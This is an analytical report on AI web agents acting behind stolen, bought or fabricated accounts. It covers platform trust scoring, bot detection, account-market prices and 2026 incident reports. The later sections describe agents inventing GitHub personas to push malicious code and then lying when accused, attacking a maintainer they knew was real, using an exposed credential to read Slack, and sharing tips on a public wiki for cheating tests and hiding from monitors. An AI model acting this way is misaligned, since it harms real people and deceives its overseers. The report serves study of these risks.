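# Compromised human accounts as cover for autonomous AI agents online

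## How accounts, bot defences and web agents work

Most large websites require people to open an account before they can post, buy or send messages. Their operators tend to give more latitude to an account with a long, ordinary history than to a new one. This practice dates from a time when the user of an account was nearly always a person or a fairly crude program. AI systems called web agents can now carry out tasks on websites by themselves, choosing their steps as they go. If a web agent acts through an account that a person built up over years, the site's operator may trust the agent as it would that person. The concern is that the agent would then pass checks that stop an ordinary bot.

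Suppose a kettle manufacturer uses a web agent to post a five-star review on a large shopping site. The agent's behaviour and the account it uses both affect whether the review appears and whether anyone later removes it.

### What a platform knows about an account

A platform records when an account opened, what its holder has bought and posted, which other accounts it interacts with, the devices and places from which its holder usually signs in, and often a payment card. According to Amazon's *Behind the scenes*, the company's models start running when a customer clicks "Write Review", and they use ties to other accounts, abuse reports from customers, review history, sign-in activity and other data that Amazon calls proprietary. Amazon's *Community Guidelines* also require customers to have spent at least $50 on the site by credit or debit card in the past 12 months, not counting promotional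 discounts, before they can post a review, so a brand-new account cannot post one immediately even if its owner is human.

Why should a past earn trust? Part of the answer is that a past takes time and money to produce. The other part is statistical, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) sets it out with a standard formula. Let r be the amount of good evidence about an account and s the amount of bad evidence, with older evidence counting for less. Then

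- belief that the account is good = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A new account has r = s = 0, so uncertainty is 1 because the platform has no evidence about it. After 48 good acts and no bad ones, belief is 0.96 and uncertainty is 0.04. If the account then posts one fake kettle review and the platform catches it, belief falls only to about 0.94. An account with a long good record is therefore useful to someone who plans a bad act, because that act will barely lower belief.

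Real systems can be stricter. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) notes that trust takes time to build and can be lost quickly, and *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) describes designs in which a single critical report bypasses averaging and suspends the account immediately. Age alone also adds little trust under a rule that discounts old evidence. Amazon's 12-month window has a similar effect because it excludes older spending. The term "aged account" is therefore slightly misleading, since it means an account old *or active* enough for a platform to trust it more than a new one, whether somebody stole it, bought it or built it up for sale.

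All of this reputation attaches to the account, and it stays there when someone else takes the controls.

### Web agents and scripted bots

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) sorts automated visitors by their underlying technology. The simplest programs fetch the raw text of a page without opening a browser. Automation frameworks such as Selenium and Playwright drive a real browser through steps a programmer wrote in advance. Most web agents put a large language model on top of such a framework, so the operator can give instructions in ordinary language.

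The agent then works in a loop, as *GapLeak* (2026) describes. The software captures the current state of the page, as code, a screenshot or both, and passes it to the model along with the task. The model picks the next action, the software carries out the click or typing, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

Someone scripting a bot to post the kettle review has to specify where the form is, which box takes the stars and what text to enter. If the shop moves the form or adds a question, the script probably fails. An agent can find the moved form and answer the new question. It can also keep working without supervision. *Mind the Web* (2025) gives the example of a standing instruction to post daily updates on the user's own LinkedIn account.

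An agent's flexibility makes it more expensive to run than a script. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a script can repeat a submission almost for free, whereas an agent uses computing power every time the model interprets a page. Somebody who wants to post ten thousand identical reviews has little reason to pay for an agent. An agent is worth its price when each visit has to look different or when the site keeps interrupting the task.

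*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) argues that widely used detectors classify visitors only as humans or bots, even though AI agents may have a distinctive rhythm, pausing while the model processes the page and then performing a burst of actions.

### One visit, check by check

Suppose the kettle maker's agent connects to the shop. The site first receives the agent's network address, which it can compare with addresses that have a history of abuse. This check is called network reputation, and Fayolle and colleagues consider it too weak to use alone because bots change addresses easily. The site can also use fingerprinting, which means identifying software or a device by traits of its connection, browser or behaviour. The opening message of an encrypted connection lists the encryption options that the visitor's software supports, and their order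 often reveals which software it is. When the page loads, a small program in it can read the browser version, screen size, fonts and plugins.

A defence provider uses signals like these to calculate a bot score, which estimates how likely a visit is to be automated. The best-documented example is from Cloudflare, whose hosting and security services were used by 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to a count cited by Fayolle and colleagues. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes a scale from 1 to 99. A score of 1 means that Cloudflare is quite certain the request was automated, 2 to 29 means "likely automated", and 30 or more means "likely human". A separate value, 0, marks requests that the system never evaluated. A request with a known malicious fingerprint immediately gets a 1, while a model trained on traffic across Cloudflare's network produces most of the other scores. The scale has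 no separate band for agents, and Cloudflare's *cf.bot_management.score* defines a low score as indicating "a bot or an automated agent".

The website's owner decides how to respond to the score. A low score may lead to a block or a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Some newer CAPTCHAs check cursor movements, cookies and device history instead of showing a puzzle. Other sites make the visitor's computer perform a calculation that takes little processing power for one visit but a lot for thousands.

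So far the agent has not said which account it means to use. These checks concern the machine and its connection, and an excellent account gives the kettle maker little or no help with them. (Cookies and device history are a partial exception, but they record the past of a browser, and a newly acquired account does not necessarily come with one.)

When someone logs in, the site can check the password and also compare the attempt with the account holder's usual network address, location, timing and browser, as NIST, the US standards institute, suggests in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* of July 2025. If the attempt looks odd, the site may issue a login challenge, such as a code sent to the holder's phone. After a successful login, the site issues a session token, the data that keeps a user signed in, usually stored in a browser cookie. From then on, the site relies on possession of that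 token. It may also monitor the session for changes in pace, typing rhythm, device or location, and it should ask the user to log in again from time to time.

Step-up verification is an extra identity check that a site asks for when an action is risky, such as a bank transfer or a change of password. NIST calls raising a session to a higher level of assurance in this way "step-up authentication". Posting a review seldom looks that risky. Amazon relies on its models and investigators, which it says examine every review before it is published. A good purchase and review history should help the kettle maker most at this stage.

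In August 2026 OpenAI let ChatGPT Work, its agent product, use websites that require a login. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a reviewer's test of the feature on his own accounts. Security measures on some sites kept him out. At an Apple dashboard he had to take over and solve a CAPTCHA himself, which took several attempts. The agent then collected the data he wanted, and he stayed logged in for later tasks. In this test the obstacles came before and during login, and having an established account did not help him avoid them, though one person's experience with a few sites proves little about defences in general.

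A successful login shows control of an account but, as Xu and Li observe, not who or what is using it. Several proposals try to fill that gap. Request signing attaches a cryptographic signature to web traffic so that a site can verify who operates the software. Agent registration would go further by tying each agent to a recorded, accountable operator, either by law or through a voluntary scheme. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which one.

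### Four ways to act through an account

The kettle maker's agent might use a compromised account, meaning a real person's account that someone else controls without permission. Gaining that control is called account takeover. It can happen through credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen username and password pairs in bulk on other sites, or through an infostealer, malware that copies passwords and session tokens from an infected device. The false review appears under the owner's name, and she may lose her account for it, while shoppers are misled and rival kettle makers lose sales. The platform can see a genuine purchase history followed by a change, perhaps an unfamiliar device, a new location or a sudden interest in kettles. It may also get a complaint from the owner, which is often the clearest signal. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of repurposed YouTube accounts, reports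 that hijackers have shifted from many small accounts towards fewer, influential ones, so an ordinary shopper's account might matter less to them than a well-known reviewer's.

A bought account is one whose holder agreed to sell it. Shoppers and rival sellers suffer the same harm as from a compromised account, but the former holder has been paid and has no reason to complain. The platform can still notice a change of device or behaviour, but it has no wronged owner to ask about it. NIST says "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective" to prevent account holders from colluding with attackers. Rented accounts belong in this category too, since the owner gives up control for money and somebody else directs the agent. A stolen account that a thief sells on is still compromised, because its owner never agreed, even if the buyer doesn't know it was stolen.

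A fabricated account is a new account opened under an invented identity. It has no owner who could consent to its use or be harmed by it, so the harm falls on shoppers, competitors and the platform. The platform can detect it mostly by what it lacks, such as purchases, contacts and a usual device. On Amazon, the $50 rule alone delays the kettle review. Many glowing ratings from accounts without a reputation can also point to what *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* calls "ballot-stuffing". If its maker keeps it active for long enough, a fabricated account becomes an aged account and may then be sold as one.

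Delegated access is an agent's use of a person's account with that person's permission. For example, a customer who likes a kettle she bought might ask her agent to post her opinion. She has consented, and it is hard to say who is harmed if the review reports her own experience. If the model invents the experience, the review misleads shoppers.

A platform may object to an agent even when the customer has allowed it. Amazon sued to stop an agent made by the AI company Perplexity from shopping on its site for users, and won a preliminary injunction. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in August 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, the court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's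 AI shopping agent*, reads the ruling as holding that it is the user who accesses the site, through the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place in September. The decision concerned an injunction, so it does not settle the whole dispute, but for now the customer's permission has legal weight even when the platform refuses.

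Delegation also makes it harder for a platform to tell who is using an account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced a service on August 25 in which the user types her password into a browser running on remote machines, and the session may persist for future tasks. Buzz Manchester, a local news outlet and a weak source on this point, reports that websites treat this as a sign-in from a new device, which is what one would expect. A new device is also a classic sign of account takeover. OpenAI also offers a browser extension that can work inside the user's existing Chrome profile, with her cookies and signed-in session, so the visit comes from a browser the platform already associates with her. Depending on where the software runs, an agent acting with the user's permission can therefore look like an account thief or be nearly indistinguishable from her, and the traffic doesn't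 show that she consented.

### Three questions

The concern about agents behind human accounts joins together claims that need separate evidence.

1. Are such accounts available? This is a question about supply: how many aged accounts are on offer, on which platforms, and whether they work when a buyer gets them.

2. Do agents use them? Evidence here has to show that someone obtained the account improperly and also that a model was choosing the steps. The latter is harder than it sounds, because scripts can run through agent tools and pose as agents, as Xu and Li warn. Delegated access is plainly in use, but it cannot stand in for abuse.

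3. Do they defeat the defences? Getting past a site is not enough to show this, since the agent might have got past with a new account too. The telling comparison would send the same agent to the same site with a new account and with an aged one, and record where each attempt stopped.

Amazon blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, compared with more than 250 million in 2023. Many people almost certainly want to post fake reviews, but these figures don't show how many of the reviews came from AI agents rather than scripts or paid humans, or from aged accounts rather than new ones. They also leave out any fake reviews that Amazon failed to block.

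## What market studies show about the sale of accounts

Of the three questions, supply is the easiest to study, because people who sell accounts have to advertise. It is harder to know what their prices refer to. Some sellers offer a code for opening a new account. Others offer a new account that is ready to use, or an account with years of posts and thousands of followers. Thieves also sell passwords to accounts without the owners' knowledge. The most thorough price data are for the codes, but a new account opened with a ten-cent code has no history that an AI agent could use as cover.

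### The price of opening an account

Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they let anyone register, on the assumption that few people have many phones. Some businesses keep large banks of phone numbers and charge customers for each code that arrives. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced a daily index of these prices, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

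According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the researchers identified seventeen sellers and concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic. A script collects the price and the number of codes on offer for each combination of country and platform. The average price gives more weight to offers with more stock. This weighting is sensible if the stock figures are accurate, but they come from the sellers, who presumably have an incentive to overstate them.

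The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

| Country | Price of one code | Platform | Price of one code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
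| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Shopify, Grindr | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that make buyers of the cards show photo ID. Sellers need many SIM cards and pass the cost on. Anton Dek, who co-led the work, thinks that high prices probably suppress malicious activity too. That is plausible for accounts that have to look Japanese, but most platforms don't require a Japanese number. As his colleague Jon Roozenbeek points out, a fake Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing.

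Messaging apps are different because other users can see the phone number and therefore the country. The researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of codes rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. They think influence campaigns were buying local numbers. The contrast between the apps and the social networks supports this, although prices can also rise because supply shrinks, for instance if an app tightens its checks before a vote. The finding doesn't show whether people, scripts or AI agents later used the accounts.

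A cheap code may also fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% with another. If a customer pays ten cents per attempt and gets no refunds, a working registration still costs only about 48 cents from the first seller and 11 cents from the second. Samuel Woolley, who reviewed the paper for *Science*, told The Jerusalem Post that the method of measuring these costs was sound. One of the sellers objected to the description of its business, saying that testers, marketers and people worried about their privacy also buy codes. The index cannot separate those customers from the rest.

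Finished accounts can be even cheaper. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, gives average prices for fake accounts across three markets in 2025. An Instagram account cost 0.8 euro cents, an X account 1.3 and a Facebook account 8.6. The Instagram price is lower than that of the code needed to open an account, perhaps because many of these accounts never went through a phone check or because an earlier customer had already used them. The report is not fully independent of the Cambridge index, since a company called Trementum ran the NATO experiment and also helped to develop the index. Ten cents is a fair round figure for a new account, though some cost less.

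### Established accounts and their asking prices

For accounts with a past, the broadest survey is by Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*. They started from web searches and earlier research, which led them to 58 trading sites, and kept the 11 where at least some adverts showed which account was for sale. Between February and June 2024 their software opened the adverts one after another and recorded the price, the seller, the description and the number of followers. They ended up with 38,253 adverts for accounts on X, Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The asking prices added up to just over $64 million, with a median of $157 according to the paper's abstract. (Its conclusion gives $120.)

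The $64 million total is a poor measure of the size of the trade, because $38 million of it came from just 345 adverts, fewer than 1% of the total, that each asked for more than $20,000. The overall median also combines platforms with very different prices. The median was $14 for a Facebook account and $17 for one on X, but $298 on Instagram and more than $750 on TikTok and YouTube. Almost anyone could therefore afford an X account with some history, but a YouTube channel is expensive enough to be a business purchase.

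Only about 30% of the adverts linked to a profile that the researchers could look up, and more than 70% of those profiles dated from the previous three and a half years. Most of the visible selling happens on ordinary websites. When the researchers searched the dark web, they found only 65 posts across six markets.

*Chameleon Channels*, the study of repurposed YouTube accounts, gives a newer and more useful measurement because its researchers looked for completed sales as well as adverts. They checked one large marketplace daily from October 2024 to March 2025 and found 25,404 listings with a combined asking price of $366.7 million. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier $64 million because it includes old listings that nobody had removed. The site disclosed amounts for only 1,590 sales, which came to $1.16 million. The average sale was $731, against an average asking price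 of $5,400.

Disclosed sales were worth about a third of 1% of what sellers were asking. The researchers suspect that public sales lean towards small, cheap channels and that many deals happen in private, which seems likely. Still, the hundreds of millions overstates the value of the market, because many of the asking prices are unrealistic.

An advert for an account does not show that anyone stole it. Selling an account breaks the platforms' rules, but Beluri and colleagues note that it is not inherently illegal, and a person who has spent years building a channel may want to sell it. The marketplace in *Chameleon Channels* asks sellers to place a random string of characters on the profile, which proves that they control the account, but a thief could pass the same check.

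Researchers can follow accounts after a sale more easily on YouTube than elsewhere, because each channel keeps a permanent identifier when its name changes. During the study, 1,024 of the channels for sale took on a new identity, typically about a month after the advert appeared. On average, these channels gained subscribers afterwards, and about 53% went on to carry material on subjects that YouTube's policies regulate, such as politics, health, news or cryptocurrency. YouTube removed few of the advertised channels. Around 85% were still there after 200 days, whether or not they had changed identity.

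This is good evidence that an audience can pass to a new owner without much resistance from viewers or the platform. It is weaker evidence about AI. The researchers used a language model to label the channels, and classed 11% of the repurposed marketplace channels as carrying AI-generated content, compared with 2% of a control group. But a person can make videos with AI tools and upload them by hand, so the difference doesn't show whether a person or an AI was operating the accounts.

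### What buyers pay for age

The effect of age on an account's price is hard to isolate because older accounts often have more followers too. *SecuritySnack* (2026), a survey of account-selling sites by the security company DomainTools, comes close to the best comparison, which would be between two accounts from the same seller and platform that differ only in age. In August 2026 one seller was asking $9 for a new X account and $20 for an old one, or $40 and $95 for packs of five, so age slightly more than doubled the price.

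I would not rely heavily on a single price list, especially as "old" could mean several things and the survey records what sites advertised, not how the accounts performed. But it shows why comparing prices between sellers can mislead. If we took the price of a new account from the NATO report, the same $20 account would look more than a thousand times as expensive as a new one. Most of that gap would reflect differences between sellers in quality, quantity and honesty.

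DomainTools thinks buyers pay more for old accounts because they escape the filters that catch new ones. A much older study, *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013), gives some support for this. The researchers bought more than 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. They explain that Twitter would disable a new account on weak early signs of misbehaviour but wanted much stronger evidence before disabling an older one, because it did not want to punish genuine users. Sellers therefore advertised "pre-aged" accounts. However, Krebs on Security (2013) reported that the researchers found little correlation between an account's age and how long it lasted after purchase.

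These findings may be compatible. The accounts in the study were mass-produced, and most had sat unused in a seller's stock, for a median of 31 days and, for one seller, nearly a year. In the trust formula, such an account scores no better than a new one, despite its old registration date. Neither the 2013 study nor the 2026 price list measures how much longer an account would last under an agent's control if a real person had used it for shopping or conversation.

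The NATO researchers also found that accounts ready to run advertisements cost considerably more than ordinary fake ones, with the largest difference on YouTube. An agent's operator would probably also value what an account can do, since an account's age only helps if it gives access to something a new account can't use.

Sellers may also cheat buyers. Thomas and colleagues left the passwords on their purchased accounts unchanged. Somebody logged back into 10% of the accounts, and 6% showed signs that the seller had resold them. One seller tried to sell the researchers the same thousand accounts three times. These findings come from Twitter's market in 2013, which differs from today's, but anyone who buys an account still depends on a stranger who knows its history better than the buyer does.

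### Where stolen accounts come from

Thieves have several ways to collect accounts in bulk. An infostealer often arrives disguised as something the victim wanted, such as a free program. A single infected laptop can give away email, shopping, social media and AI accounts together. The thief may want only one of these and sell the rest to other criminals. (A stolen token sometimes lets the buyer continue a session without knowing the password.)

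Phishing means tricking people into handing over their login details, typically with a copy of a site's sign-in page. It takes more work per victim than malware that collects everything automatically, but it lets a thief target a particular person, such as a reviewer with a large following. Credential stuffing works because people reuse passwords, so a leak from a small forum can open accounts on much more valuable sites. Nearly all attempts fail, but at a hypothetical success rate of one in a thousand, a list of a million username and password pairs would yield a thousand accounts.

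The advertised marketplace prices apply to people who have to buy accounts, and they may overstate what an established account costs someone with direct access to stolen data. A criminal who steals accounts does not pay $157 for each one. If an infostealer has already captured a bank login, the shopping account that came with it is practically free.

An open marketplace that offers old, high-scoring Reddit accounts in quantity is certainly suspicious, but I think DomainTools goes too far in calling the sale of such accounts "near-certain evidence" of theft. It argues that high scores take years of real participation, but owners sometimes sell their accounts, and some sellers build up accounts for the purpose. On the dark web, sellers openly advertise stolen credentials. *Criminal clickbait*, an analysis of adverts for account credentials, found that the asking price had no effect on how many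 views an advert attracted. This does not mean that buyers ignore price, because views are not purchases.

Official figures cover losses from account takeover rather than the sale of accounts. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports that the FBI put these losses at $359.7 million in 2025, less than 2% of all cybercrime losses reported by Americans. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* describes the total as an undercount because an unknown number of victims never come forward. An FBI brochure omits account takeover from its list of the ten costliest crime types but includes credit card and check fraud, which had smaller losses of $282 million. The FBI apparently counts account takeover separately from those types, and the same case might fall under more than one heading.

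ScamWatchHQ, a weak source, puts the number of account takeover complaints at 4,700. If that is right, the average loss was about $76,500. People lose sums like that when someone empties their bank or investment account. A person whose shopping account is used to post false reviews may lose no money and have nothing to report. The FBI's total therefore shows that account takeover is a serious crime, but it doesn't measure how many accounts are available to agents.

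### What crackdowns have achieved

Thomas and colleagues ran the clearest test so far of a mass shutdown with Twitter in 2013. They bought accounts, found patterns in how the sellers had registered them, and searched a year of registrations for the same patterns, which identified several million accounts. Twitter disabled 95% of the accounts traced to these sellers. Prices hardly changed, and deliveries continued without much delay, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already suspended when they arrived.

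After the shutdown, customers kept paying about the same prices but received mostly useless goods. If the researchers had tracked only prices, they would have concluded that the shutdown failed. Any price index has this problem unless it also regularly tests what sellers deliver.

Checks at registration had a more visible effect on prices. Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for accounts without one. On other services, phone-verified accounts cost up to 150 times as much as a Twitter account without phone verification. The researchers did not have permission to buy and test these phone-verified accounts.

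Laws have had mixed or still uncertain results. Russia banned registration of accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 the sellers in the Cambridge index had suspended codes for Russian numbers, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge researchers suggest using their index to measure the law's effect once the government implements it.

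None of these was a police operation, and the evidence on police operations is limited. When Beluri and colleagues looked for dark-web markets that earlier papers had described, many were gone, some because of takedowns and others for reasons such as connection errors. The researchers found more forums through directories, and six hidden markets still offered accounts. This suggests the trade continues after individual sites close, but without figures from before and after a raid, we cannot say how much business the police stopped and how much moved to other sites.

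Investigators also struggle to trace payments to sellers. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit examined ten cryptocurrency payments from the NATO experiment to sellers of fake likes and comments. It could reliably trace only four, because the other six went through payment services that pool their customers' funds. The unit estimated that one seller had received about $265,000 over two years, a modest income for a business that can sell worldwide.

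### Stolen AI subscriptions

A web agent may depend on two accounts, one on the website and one that gives it access to a language model. AI companies can suspend customers who misuse their models, and they usually hold each customer's email address, payment details and record of use. If the kettle maker's agent runs on a stolen subscription, those records lead to the subscriber. The shop and the AI company would then blame two different innocent people for the review.

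Access to AI services is also for sale. One shop in the DomainTools survey advertised accounts for ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the programming tool Cursor alongside email and social media accounts. The Cambridge index also tracks codes for registering with OpenAI. But sellers can open accounts under invented names or resell subscriptions they bought, so these offers do not show how many of the accounts were stolen. Many buyers probably just want a cheaper subscription or live in a country where the service is not available.

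A stolen subscription has weaknesses as cover. If an agent works all day, the owner may notice that her allowance has run out or find strange tasks in her history. The company may notice a sudden change in location or use. Running a downloadable model on one's own computer is a simpler way to avoid an AI company's records. Stolen subscriptions matter most to people who want the best commercial models but do not want the provider to know who they are.

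### When would an established account be worth the money?

Compare two operators who both need one working account at all times. One buys a fresh account for $0.10 whenever the old one disappears. The other buys a single established account for $157, the median asking price in the 2024 survey. If a fresh account lasts one day, the first operator spends ten cents a day, and the second needs

$157 / $0.10 per day = 1,570 days

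to bring the daily cost down to the same level. That is about four years and four months.

The assumed one-day lifetime favours the established account. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues checked 30,011 fake accounts five weeks after buying likes, comments and other activity from them, and platforms had removed an average of 50.4%. The share removed ranged from 4% on TikTok to 82% on X and 96% on the Russian network VKontakte. If X removed accounts at a steady rate, the average fake account there would last about 20 days, and the $157 account would have to survive nearly 90 years to match its cost per day. But these accounts had already lasted long enough to deliver the purchased activity, so the average for new accounts is probably shorter.

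The calculation also leaves out most of the costs. Registrations fail, each new account needs a profile, and work stops whenever a platform removes an account. Restarting an AI agent also adds computing costs. If these costs came to $5 per fresh account, another invented figure, the established account would only have to last 31 days. On the price list for X accounts, an old account cost $20 and a new one $9, so the old account would need to last just over twice as long. The result depends so much on the omitted costs that the 1,570 days should not be read as a forecast.

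Hardly anyone would pay $157 for an account merely to replace a supply of ten-cent ones, so the buyer must want something that the cheap accounts cannot do. On YouTube, that is mostly reaching an existing audience. The kettle maker needs an account that can post at all, because of Amazon's $50 rule. A new account that can post therefore costs at least $50.12 including the code, minus whatever the purchases are worth to the buyer. If Amazon closed each account after one review, a $157 account that survived would become the cheaper option at the fourth review. However, the $157 is a price for social media accounts, and neither marketplace study covers accounts on shopping sites.

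## What incident reports show about agents and accounts

To find out whether AI agents use the accounts that are for sale, we need cases where somebody could see which account an agent used and how the agent came to use it. AI companies, a government institute and independent researchers published several such cases in 2026. Most come from tests. Testers keep a record of what the model wrote and did, so there is little doubt that a model was choosing the steps, but they also create conditions that an ordinary user never meets. In the best-documented case, the agent made up people rather than borrowing anybody's account.

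### Two invented people on GitHub

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

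Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so the count depends heavily on where AISI drew the line between one action and the next. Runs are a better unit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives nine runs out of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5, and AISI's figures work out to one run in 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine is still a small number, and all nine runs come from one exercise.

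The worst episode took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change, known as a pull request, to a public project, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent looked into who maintained one such project and then proposed a change containing malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people will later install. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the change looked like an ordinary bug fix and that a second account, posing as an independent reviewer, vouched for it. Neither account had any standing on its own, but together they looked like two strangers who agreed.

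The agent also wrote to people directly. It sent harmful files in some messages, and in others it tried to persuade the recipient, or the recipient's AI coding tool, to run the code.

Another GitHub user called the agent's code change malicious. The agent denied this, then submitted a new version of the harmful code while claiming to have fixed an innocent mistake. It edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it thought several cases came close to causing harm because the outcome depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

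As far as the published reports show, the code exposed the agent, not the profiles. The code would have been just as malicious coming from an account with five years of good contributions. The maintainer might have read it less carefully, but this one case is not enough to tell how much less.

An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these, so they started with existing accounts, much as a buyer of accounts would. However, the accounts were fabricated and had never belonged to a real person. AISI dates the whole episode to 25–28 July, so they were at most about four days old, and I doubt that their age earned them any trust. The reuse does show that an account can outlast the agent that opened it, so stopping one run does not shut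 down the accounts it created.

AISI gives several caveats. It had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. The public does not get the models without those filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, which may push a model towards forbidden ones. But agents also went out of scope in some correctly configured runs. AISI had never told the agents not to deceive people, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

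These caveats make the incident a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, but they weaken it much less as evidence of what agents can do. The agent opened accounts, played two characters and answered an accusation in public, although nobody had instructed it to do any of these things.

### A real maintainer mistaken for an invented one

Mythos 5 may not have known that it was dealing with a real person's account. During the exercise, it called the people it targeted "personas". If it sincerely believed they were characters in a game, the incident would be weaker evidence of how it treats real people.

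AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this by replaying the incident. When an agent's work grows too long for the model to process at once, the software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, all indicating that the maintainer was a real human with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue the task, with another model simulating the internet, and separately asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

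Mythos 5 gave the right answer more often than not after about four clarifications, but with all 16 clarifications in place it continued the attack in all 25 runs. This count includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Several other models from Anthropic and OpenAI showed a similar but smaller gap between their answers and their actions. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 did not attack at all.

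The models' most common reason for calling the maintainer fake, given in 90% of answers, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool. They also cited the mention of such tools in the maintainer's biography (83%) and the maintainer's approval of changes within about a minute of proposing them (45%). Many human programmers do all of these things. A person who works with AI leaves some of the same traces as an automated account, and the models took those traces as evidence that a genuine account was fake. Platforms could make the same mistake about their own users.

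Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", since every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that let the model finish its task. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect. Mythos 5 could identify the victim when asked and attacked anyway, so I would not rely on a model that is willing to invent an identity to refuse to take over a real account out of concern for its owner. However, the experiment concerned an attack on a maintainer's project during a cybersecurity challenge, and did not test whether the model would take somebody else's account if offered it.

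### Credentials that people had left exposed

OpenAI's agents have also used login credentials that people had left exposed. This differs from the GitHub episode because the access already belonged to someone. If an exposed credential opens a person's account, the agent compromises that account by logging in, without anyone having to buy the credential or break in. But many credentials belong to programs. A key that connects one company system to another has no purchase history or friends, so no website would mistake its user for a long-standing customer.

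OpenAI's own testing includes an example of the second kind. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation based on 54,218 tasks from Codex, the company's programming agent. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, received 34 flags for more serious misconduct, or about one for every 1,600 tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. In one of the flagged cases, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. Astra had fewer flags than Sol in total, but more for searching for credentials.

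These agents gained access. An agent that uses someone else's key to read a private Slack channel does so to get the messages, and a day-old key would work just as well. Nothing in the Slack case suggests that Astra had any use for a person's reputation.

### Accounts that named OpenAI

In another case, roughly half the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, the company that ran them, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes how the agents spent roughly two months on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. They used its pages as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in the tests that OpenAI was running on them. Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective attributed more than 15,000 edits to the agents.

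Usernames like "OpenAIResearcher" were useless as cover, because a moderator who wondered where the edits came from could see the company's name in the list of users. The names were still somewhat misleading, since "OpenAIResearcher" suggests a human employee rather than an AI agent. A moderator also could not have relied on the name, because anyone can choose it for an account. Firmer confirmation came only when OpenAI acknowledged the incident, after Reuters had reported it.

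Oddly, the agents did little to disguise their names, though they did try to hide in other ways. Some of the tips they exchanged were about concealing their behaviour from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find.

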